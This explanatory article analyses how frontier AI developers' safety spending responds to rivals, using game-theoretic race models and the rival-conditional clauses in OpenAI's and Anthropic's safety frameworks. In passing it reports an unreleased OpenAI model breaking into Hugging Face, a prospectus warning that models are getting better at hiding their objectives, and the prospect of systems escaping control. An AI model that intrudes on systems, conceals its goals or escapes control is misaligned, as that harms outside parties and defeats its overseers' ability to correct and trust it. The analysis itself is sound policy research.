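# How AI developers' willingness to invest in safety depends on rivals' safety investments

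## What does it mean for a developer's safety investment to depend on its rivals'?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build the most capable AI systems, and each spends something on keeping those systems from causing harm. How much to spend depends partly on the competition. A developer that tests a new model for three extra months may lose customers to one that does not, and a developer that skips the tests may cause an accident that hurts the whole industry, or everyone. The question became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for "pacing the frontier". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes this as a proposal for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Economists use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend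 on other people's choices, to study questions such as whether one company would slow down while the others carried on, and whether it would want a rule that slowed them all.

Safety investment is the money, computing power or staff time a developer spends, or the delay it accepts, to make its systems less likely to cause harm. A developer's willingness to invest is the most it would invest in a safety measure, given what it believes about the danger and its rivals. Those beliefs matter a lot because a developer cannot see its rivals' plans and nobody can measure the danger precisely.

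### What safety costs a developer

Much safety work mainly requires data and labour. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, lists collecting extra training data, further alignment training (which teaches a model to behave as its makers intend) and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Safety work on more capable systems also takes large amounts of computing power, or compute, and the resulting loss of speed or sales is easiest to see there.

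Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that is assumed to start with 45 percent of its chips serving customers, 50 percent in capability research and 5 percent in safety research. If the laboratory raises safety to 15 percent by taking chips from customers, their share falls by more than a fifth and it has less to sell. If it takes the chips from capability research instead, that research slows by about 11 percent, because Gan's baseline assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute. Real proposals are larger. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

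Safety spending can also benefit the company that pays for it. Tsoy considers competing travel agencies that run chatbots on the same supplier's model. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from the rest. Competition then generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The result depends on the agencies paying for their own accidents, and Tsoy limits it to lower-impact errors, excluding catastrophes. A developer whose system caused a catastrophe would bear only part of the harm. The hard cases are therefore safety measures that mostly protect other people and slow the developer down or reduce its sales.

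### Best responses in a game of High and Low safety

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose High or Low safety. The table gives A's payoff, which includes its profits, the cost of its safety work and any harm it suffers. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses High** | 5 | 1 |
| **A chooses Low** | 4 | 2 |

A's best response is the choice that serves A best, given what B chooses. If B chooses High, A does better with High (5 rather than 4). If B chooses Low, A does better with Low (2 rather than 1). Each developer therefore matches its rival, and the game has two equilibria, both High and both Low, in which neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Both developers prefer the first, but if both are at Low, a developer that switches to High alone loses a point. Economists call safety choices strategic complements when, as here,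 more safety investment by one developer makes its rival want to invest more too.

A must usually choose before it sees what B does. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B choosing High. On average, High then gives A 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) points, and Low gives 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The difference is 2*p* − 1, so A prefers High only if it thinks B is more likely than not to choose High. This difference also measures A's willingness to invest in High safety beyond the cost already in the table. If A is certain that B will choose High, it would give up as much as one more point for High safety. If it puts the chance at 75 percent, it would give up as much as half a point.

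If the 4 becomes a 6, a careless developer gains more from facing a careful one, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Low is now better for A whether B chooses High (6 against 5) or Low (2 against 1). Both developers choose Low and get 2 each, although they would get 5 each if both chose High. B's choice changes A's payoff by four points but doesn't affect what A does, because Low gives A one point more than High whatever A expects B to do. In the sense that matters here, a developer's safety investment depends on its rivals' only if the rivals' choices change its own best response.

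If the 1 also becomes a 3, a careful developer does tolerably well even against a careless one. A still prefers Low if B chooses High, but it now prefers High if B chooses Low, because it gets 3 rather than 2. Each developer wants to do the opposite of its rival, and in equilibrium one is careful and gets 3 while the other is careless and gets 6. Safety choices are then strategic substitutes, meaning that a developer wants less safety when its rival chooses more.

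Many arguments for racing to build AI assume the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out such a matrix for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work), then rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, opponents respond to each other's choices, which the dilemma leaves out. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm in their model can convincingly commit to a slower and safer pace, its competitors should slow down too. That makes the firms' safety choices complements.

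Small changes in circumstances can change how a developer responds to its rivals. In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each choose between releasing a system now and testing it for a period first. A firm that releases alone keeps the larger share of the market later, but its system may prove unsafe, and on average an immediate release loses money at first. If the test is flawless and the head start is worth more than the loss a lone early releaser expects, each firm releases at once whatever the other does, though both would earn more by waiting. If the head start is instead worth between half of that loss and all of it, each firm copies the other, because two firms that release together split the market and so split the loss. When tests are weak and the two systems share the same flaws, one firm releases and the other holds back if the danger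 is in a middle range.

### The race, spillover and information effects

The payoffs in such a table bundle together several reasons why a rival's safety might matter. It helps to pull them apart.

The race effect is the change in a developer's safety choice because a rival's caution or haste alters who is likely to be first. Suppose developers A and B both test for eight weeks before release, and B cuts its testing to two. If A keeps to eight weeks, it launches after B, and customers who settle in with B may stay there, so A trims its own testing. B's caution may also tempt A to hurry, by giving A a chance to launch first. Models of races are largely about when each response happens.

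The spillover effect is the change in a developer's safety investment that occurs because a rival's safety work alters the danger they share or yields methods both can use. Suppose B publishes a cheap way to detect deception in a model, and A adopts it and shuts down its own project to build one. B's safety work has reduced A's safety spending, quite possibly without making A's systems less safe. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses deliberate spillovers, such as joint testing and pooled resources, and warns that fear of antitrust law may deter them. Even without that fear, a developer may invest too little in safety work that others can use. Tsoy's model supplier does safety training that benefits every firm downstream, yet may underinvest because its fees return only part of the gain.

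Shared danger tends to push in the other direction, making a developer's care worth more when its rival is also careful. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that a serious incident with any company's frontier system could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. Suppose a careless system has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins both developers, a careful one has a 10 percent chance, and the two risks are independent. If B is careful, A's switch from careless to careful raises the chance that both avoid ruin from 54 to 81 percent, a gain of 27 points. If B is careless, the same switch raises it from 36 to 54 percent, a gain of only 18. In an extreme case of this logic, modeled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms in a crowded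 enough market keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so they may as well try to win.

The information effect is the change in a developer's safety investment that occurs because a rival's behaviour reveals what the rival knows about the danger. If B finishes a system much like A's and holds it back for months without explanation, A cannot see B's test results, but it may reasonably suspect that B found a problem and test its own system harder. A quick release can also give A information. In the game that Choi and colleagues analyse, a release shows whether the released system is safe, so a firm with a similar system may prefer to wait and see how its rival's release turns out. B's haste then makes A more cautious, whereas the race effect would make A less cautious.

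A single event can produce all of these effects. Suppose B postpones a launch by six months for extra tests and publishes its testing methods. A feels less pressure to launch early, so it can test more, or it may speed up to take advantage of the delay. A can also borrow B's methods and spend less on its own, but the delay suggests that the danger is larger than A had thought, which is a reason to spend more. Whether A's safety budget rises or falls depends on the sizes of these effects, and an outsider who sees only the budget cannot tell which of them changed it. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), comes close to separating them. It divides the obstacle to slowing down into the developer's impatience, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest for first place, and calculates the size of each, but it does not include learning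 from rivals.

### What each developer knows, and what its rivals know

The information effect exists only because developers have different signals. A signal is a developer's private, imperfect evidence about how dangerous a system is or how well a safety measure works, such as an internal test result or an engineer's report of odd behaviour. Signals about AI may be getting less reliable. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure how aligned they are may decline.

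The formulas of Choi and colleagues show how much a rival's experience can add to a weak signal. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its unreleased system is unsafe. Its test catches half of all unsafe systems and never raises a false alarm, so a clean result lowers the chance to 11 percent. A rival then releases a system with related flaws (a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both are safe or neither is). The developer's estimate drops to about 5 percent if the rival's system proves safe, and rises to 43 percent, despite the clean test, if it proves unsafe.

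How much a rival's evidence should count depends on which of the kinds of value described in auction theory is at stake. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) explains them with everyday goods. A dinner with a celebrity has a private value, because what it is worth to you doesn't depend on what other bidders would pay. A raw diamond has a common value, because any dealer can resell the cut stones for about the same money. Dealers estimate that sum differently, and each would estimate it better if they knew the others' estimates. Most goods have both kinds of value. A house is worth something to its buyer for its location and floor plan, and something for its possible resale price. Values are interdependent when the worth of something to one party depends partly on signals that others hold, as with the diamond and, in part, the house.

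A safety measure's value to a developer is partly private and partly common. The private part depends on the developer's own circumstances, such as how much its customers reward reliability or how many chips it can spare. The common part depends on facts that are the same for every developer, such as whether systems trained by current methods are likely to escape control and whether a given safeguard would stop them. If a rival has tested that safeguard and found it useless, the safeguard is worth less to everyone, including developers that don't know the result. The private part makes a rival's actions harder to interpret, since a rival that installs a safeguard because a large bank insisted on it has revealed little about the danger. Paul Milgrom worked out around 1980 how bidders behave when both kinds of value are present. Safety differs from an auction, though, because only one bidder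 wins the item, while a safer system protects people who paid nothing for it.

### A measure of one's own and a rule for everyone

A developer can spend on safety by adopting a measure itself, or by accepting and perhaps lobbying for a common rule (a limit or standard that binds every competing developer). Its willingness to pay for one is weak evidence of its willingness to pay for the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the table, switching to High safety unilaterally lowers A's payoff by one point whatever B does, so A will not switch. A rule that forced both to High would raise A's payoff from 2 to 5, so A should be willing to give up as much as three points to get it. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues has the same implication in the University of Chicago's account, which says firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice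 safety to keep pace. In the original table, the rule is worth three points to developers stuck at Low, but it gives a pair already at High only insurance against a slide. In the version with substitutes, the rule would raise the careful developer's payoff from 3 to 5 and lower the careless one's from 6 to 5, so the careless one has reason to oppose it.

Anthropic's prospectus shows both kinds of willingness. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that other developers might not take comparable precautions, in which case its own efforts might not be enough to contain the danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as committing Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company) without waiting for anyone else, while the remaining steps for pacing frontier AI development have to apply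 across the industry.

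## What do developers' own safety policies say about rivals?

Most leading AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, a voluntary document that lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards it will put in place before releasing, or sometimes before building, a system that has them. Some of these documents also set out what the company will do if its competitors are more or less careful than it is, which makes them the closest thing to a published best response. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts such frameworks among the foundations of AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

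### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A system at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one at the Critical threshold may open a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI commits not to release a High system until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it requires such safeguards for a Critical system during development as well.

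A section on marginal risk makes an exception if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, and may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area of capability. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are. The exception permits but does not require OpenAI to lower its safeguards, and it gives no reason to raise them.

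Marginal risk is the extra danger that one system adds to the danger already present. Suppose that attackers who can get expert help from an unguarded model have a 10 percent chance each year of carrying out a major attack. If only OpenAI has a model capable of giving that help, strong safeguards might cut the chance to 1 percent. Once a rival offers a similar model without safeguards, attackers use that one instead, and the chance is near 10 percent whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent much less harm but cost as much as before.

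This reasoning works best for misuse, where an attacker can switch from one model to another. It is weaker for systems that might cause harm on their own, because a rival's badly controlled system does not stop OpenAI's from causing harm too. In the earlier example, where either developer's system might ruin both developers, a rival's carelessness reduced the value of a developer's own care by only a third. OpenAI's exception nevertheless covers all three areas, including self-improvement.

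The requirement that OpenAI stay safer than the rival becomes weaker as the rival's safeguards do. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can meet the requirement with few of its own, and the main constraint is its own judgement about overall risk. The exception also does not oblige OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary assessment of a release. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and one factor it weighs is the baseline risk from other companies' models, including public evidence of how well those companies guard them. Because this is part of the ordinary assessment, the conditions attached to the exception do not apply. Careless rivals raise the baseline, so a weakly guarded OpenAI model would appear to add less risk than it would if rivals were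 careful.

Rivals' releases affect the thresholds less. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2025 cannot stop the same capability from counting as High.

Fortune (2025) reported that under the new policy, OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The policy's wording supports that reading, but the framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical system until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to revise the document before it reached that level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity, and needed stronger safeguards.

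By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) attributes the rewrite to Astra's capabilities and to a break-in by another unreleased OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20 percent more computing power. Both causes came from OpenAI's own systems, so the company did not increase its safety investment in response to a rival's choice. The rewrite may change the rival exception.

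OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy it unless added safeguards bring the risk down. This test has no exception for cases where rivals are careless, and the document mentions other companies' models only as a source of information. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but a safeguard lowered under that framework would presumably have to pass the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s test as well.

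### What Anthropic promised before 2026, and why it changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI describes it, the policy paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment was unilateral, since it did not depend on what rivals did. But in a footnote to version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

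Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the commitment. Anthropic said the reason was a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

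The new policy has two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other lists what Anthropic believes the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to taking those measures alone.

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and the industry standard widens as models become more dangerous. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously. For models that could automate AI research, the industry standard is a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic's own plan for these models includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development,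 systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports with outside review. Anthropic adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

Even the commitments in the company column are less binding than the word suggests. Anthropic sets out much of its planned work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes the goals there as public targets that it will grade itself against. Its obligations to publish reports and seek reviews are firmer than its obligations to reach a given level of safety.

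In the industry column, Anthropic would set security requirements according to the strongest likely attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models. If a rival joined, Anthropic might therefore need less protection against theft. The two developers' spending on security would then be strategic substitutes, but the lower spending would not reduce safety, contrary to the usual worry about a race to the bottom.

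### The three cases in Appendix A

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains unilateral plans, conditional commitments that bind the company only if competitors are in a stated position, and recommendations. Two of the conditional commitments concern a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The table states each as a rule, using the policy's wording.

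| If Anthropic has evidence that... | it will... | Effect on Anthropic's safety |
|---|---|---|
| it has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead | Rises when rivals are far behind; may fall when they catch up |
| every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | Rises with rivals' safety |
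| a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Rises with a rival's safety |

The rule for a clear lead is about the race effect. Anthropic is obliged to wait only while no rival is about to overtake it, regardless of how careful those rivals are. If a reckless competitor catches up, the obligation ends just as a second highly capable system makes the world more dangerous.

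The rule for careful competitors makes safety choices strategic complements, but it requires strong evidence that every close competitor is careful, so a single careless or secretive company can keep it from applying. If four competitors were close enough to count, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of providing such evidence, the condition would be met only 41 percent of the time.

The rule on better safeguards applies to models of any capability. Suppose Anthropic had strong evidence that OpenAI's new monitoring worked significantly better than its own and that it could run something similar for the same 20 percent of extra computing power. Anthropic would have to make a serious attempt to match it. It would not have to if the monitoring needed 40 percent on its own systems. The rule is therefore better at spreading inexpensive improvements than expensive ones, because it exempts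 developers whose costs would be higher.

None of these rules covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which nobody can tell whether one is. Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. In such a race, Anthropic may argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risk others already create. If it relies on that argument while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors, must also explicitly approve the decision. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not require itself in this case to stay safer than the rival it points to.

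The two companies also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI needs confirmation about a rival before it may lower its safeguards, so they stay in place when it lacks that information. Appendix A obliges Anthropic to delay only if it has strong or clear evidence about competitors, so without that evidence it may proceed. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a rule applies and will have to use its judgement. Since developers know little about one another's internal tests, this difference in the burden of proof may matter more in practice than the wording of the rules.

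### Changes since February 2026

The three rules have kept the same wording from version 3.0 to version 3.4, but the text around them has changed. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification of a freedom it already had. The addition gives critics some reassurance about the company's intentions, but it does not oblige Anthropic to pause.

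Anthropic has also redefined the threshold at which the first two rules take effect. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Some readers thought that doubling researchers' productivity would also count. In version 3.1, Anthropic ruled that out and required the overall pace of progress to double, which is harder to reach because doubling research effort need not double progress.

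Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles for reasons plausibly connected to automated research and seems likely to accelerate further. If AI tools only keep progress from slowing down, the threshold is not met, however much they help. In November 2026, the Straits Times article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding compares progress with and without AI's help, so it does not settle whether the pace has doubled in the sense the policy requires.

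### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European code

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contained a broader and vaguer condition than OpenAI's. The company recommended certain safeguards to the whole industry, arguing that they do little for society unless everyone applies them, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted them. This condition allows the company to do less on safety if rivals do not adopt the protocols, without the confirmation and public notice that OpenAI requires of itself.

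Meta's framework, from the same month, made its definition of danger depend on rivals. Its most serious category was for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this may exclude a Meta model if a rival's model already makes the scenario possible. Unlike OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, Meta's standard can change with each competitor's release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, lets a company reduce some of its evaluation work if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The company must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison. Companies rarely know that much about a competitor's model, so they will usually compare against one of their own earlier models. The reference model must itself be safe, so a company cannot use a rival's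 carelessness to justify doing less evaluation.

### Do such clauses empty the pledge?

Critics argue that a safety pledge matters most when it is hardest to keep, which is when a careless competitor is close behind. A clause that releases the company in those conditions removes the pledge when it is needed. The company also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, using evidence that outsiders cannot see. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose list of complaints about Anthropic includes the charge that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered the wider list by pointing to sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's SB 53, and thezvi agrees that these were sacrifices. They are evidence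 of what the company is willing to invest, but they give competitors less to rely on than a pledge would, because Anthropic could stop making them without breaking its word.

Any standard that measures a company against its competitors is also open to the objection that a company may be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. thezvi wrote that "Reality does not grade on a curve" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, referring to faults that OpenAI shares with other developers.

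The usual reply is that developers would not keep a pledge that ignores rivals. In the earlier game of High and Low safety, a developer that chooses High loses a point if its rival stays at Low, so it has a reason to abandon its promise as soon as the rival's choice is clear. On this view, a company that states its exceptions in advance, and has to announce when it uses them, is more honest than one that makes an absolute promise and rewrites it under pressure. Anthropic's history can support either side. It dropped its main commitment before the feared situation had arisen, which suggests both that the promise was fragile and that nothing outside the company enforced it.

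Anthropic argues that keeping the pledge could make the world less safe, because careless developers would carry on while careful ones lost influence. Whether that is right depends on how rivals respond. If they would go at the same speed regardless, one developer's pause mostly changes who is in front. If their best response to a credible slowdown is to slow down too, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, then a developer that drops the pledge also loses the chance to slow its rivals. In its policy, Anthropic assumes the first response when it explains why it cannot act alone, but hopes for something like the second when it argues that commitments such as those in Appendix A may help to avoid a race to the bottom.

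A conditional commitment can influence a rival only if the rival believes its safety work will be noticed. At present, Anthropic would have to judge that work from what competitors choose to disclose. Its policy proposes that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough. Those third parties could supply the evidence required before Anthropic's rule on careful competitors can bind the company.

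## When does a rival's lower safety lower a developer's own?

OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's rules both rest on a guess about how developers react to careless competitors. Economists and AI researchers have modelled that reaction. In most of the models, when one developer invests less in safety, its rivals do too. In some, the rivals don't react, and in a few they become more careful. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how much a developer loses by coming second and how the developers' separate efforts combine into the safety they share.

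### A race won by capability minus safety

Much of the later work starts from a race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) described in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing one. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk, because only the winner's AI can do harm.

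Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest follower by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth at most about *s* − *D* to it. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore does better by overtaking only if *s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader chooses safety *D*/*e*, the highest level at which the follower has no reason to overtake, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

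With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To catch up, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2. Staying behind is worth half of 0.4, also 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by catching up. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the follower could have overtaken it with a safety level just under 0.4, which would have been worth almost 0.4, while staying behind would have been worth only 0.3.

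If the follower's safety is *f*, the leader wins with any safety level up to *f* + *D*, and its best response is the highest of these. A follower that cuts its safety from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore lowers the leader's from 0.4 to 0.3. Safety choices are strategic complements here, and the leader matches the follower's cuts point for point as long as it is short of complete safety.

The danger depends on the gap and on enmity. With the same gap of 0.2, a leader facing an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, but at an enmity of 0.2 or less it chooses complete safety. If the gap shrinks to 0.05 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also find, surprisingly, that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

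Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine another way to make losing less bad. Developers would promise in advance to donate much of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, and the losers would value those donations too. Suppose the developers pledge half the prize and value a donation 60 percent as much as keeping the money. In the example above, effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The promise has to be credible, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to escape it.

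The race model fits a contest in which the first developer to finish determines the whole outcome. It fits today's market less well, because several companies sell systems of similar ability at the same time and any of those systems might cause harm.

### Fixed resources and the number of rivals

In the race above, safety slows a team directly, while in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it uses up resources that could have gone to speed. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources in this model, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Dziuda says in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that the race becomes riskier with more firms because they try to outpace one another.

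A much cruder model than theirs shows why this might happen. Suppose all firms have equal budgets, and a firm's chance of finishing first is its share of the industry's spending on speed. The chance that its AI is safe is the fraction of its budget that it spends on safety, and a firm gains only if it wins and its AI is safe. A firm with no rivals would spend nothing on speed. Two firms would each spend a third of their budgets on it, and five firms would each spend 44 percent. A firm that speeds up raises its chance of winning by lowering its rivals' chances, and in a larger field the rivals' combined chance is greater. Spending 1 percent more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about half a percent when there are two firms and about 0.8 percent when there are five.

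In this crude model, if one of the two firms raises its spending on speed from a third of its budget to half, the other's best response is to raise its own from a third to just under 37 percent. It cuts its safety spending by about three percentage points after its rival has cut by 17. The leader in the race of Armstrong and colleagues responds much more strongly, because a leader that falls behind in that race is certain to lose, while falling behind here only lowers a firm's odds of winning.

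In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race at an expected loss once the market exceeds a critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at that size. According to the Harris School article, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because they can then spend more on both safety and capability. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. The article also reports that a public project built for safety could encourage private developers to be more cautious too.

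*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a related explanation for racing at an expected loss. Investors normally wait longer before making a risky, irreversible investment if they would lose more from a mistake. In a race to AGI, however, a developer would suffer the loss from a shared catastrophe whether it races or waits, so that loss cancels out and the decision depends only on the prize. The loss cancels out completely only if the developer's own choice doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 20 percent when a developer stays out and 30 percent when it joins, the developer has to weigh the extra 10 points against its chance of winning. The argument is therefore strongest for a small entrant in a crowded field and weakest for one of two leaders.

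Having more rivals can instead make developers less reckless, as Polborn (2025) found using a different model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, published a year before the joint paper. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict a technology, and looser restrictions make its product stronger. Loosening them past an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the least restricted product. If *N* developers have equally strict limits, the gain from loosening one's own slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*². This gain is largest with two developers and shrinks as more join, because a small advantage is then less likely to change who wins.

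The table compares the three models. Its entries for Armstrong and colleagues' race apply when the teams know one another's capabilities, those capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and enmity is 1.

| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues: average chance of disaster | 83% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Crude budget model: share spent on speed | 33% | 40% | 44% | 47% |
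| Polborn: gain from slightly looser limits (two firms = 100) | 100 | 89 | 64 | 36 |

The models' results differ partly because the models differ in how much of the danger a developer creates for itself. In the first two, a developer's carelessness matters only if that developer wins, which becomes less likely as rivals enter. In Polborn's, a developer that goes beyond the common limit endangers itself whether or not it wins, so having more rivals reduces its gain from recklessness but not the added danger to itself.

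Gan's results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also depend on this. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, each laboratory races harder as the number grows, because it contributes a smaller share of the hazard. If every new laboratory adds its own full hazard, each may slow down, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

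The race effect also appears large in Gan's model. When laboratories devote half their compute to capability research, delaying by one more month would reduce the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Impatience and the harm that falls on others would together make a laboratory give up only about 0.0075 of that reduction to save a month. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for first place. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model's laboratories would spend half their compute on research, rather than measuring it from developers' behaviour. If real laboratories would race more slowly than those in the model, the contest matters less.

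### Whether safety efforts multiply or add up

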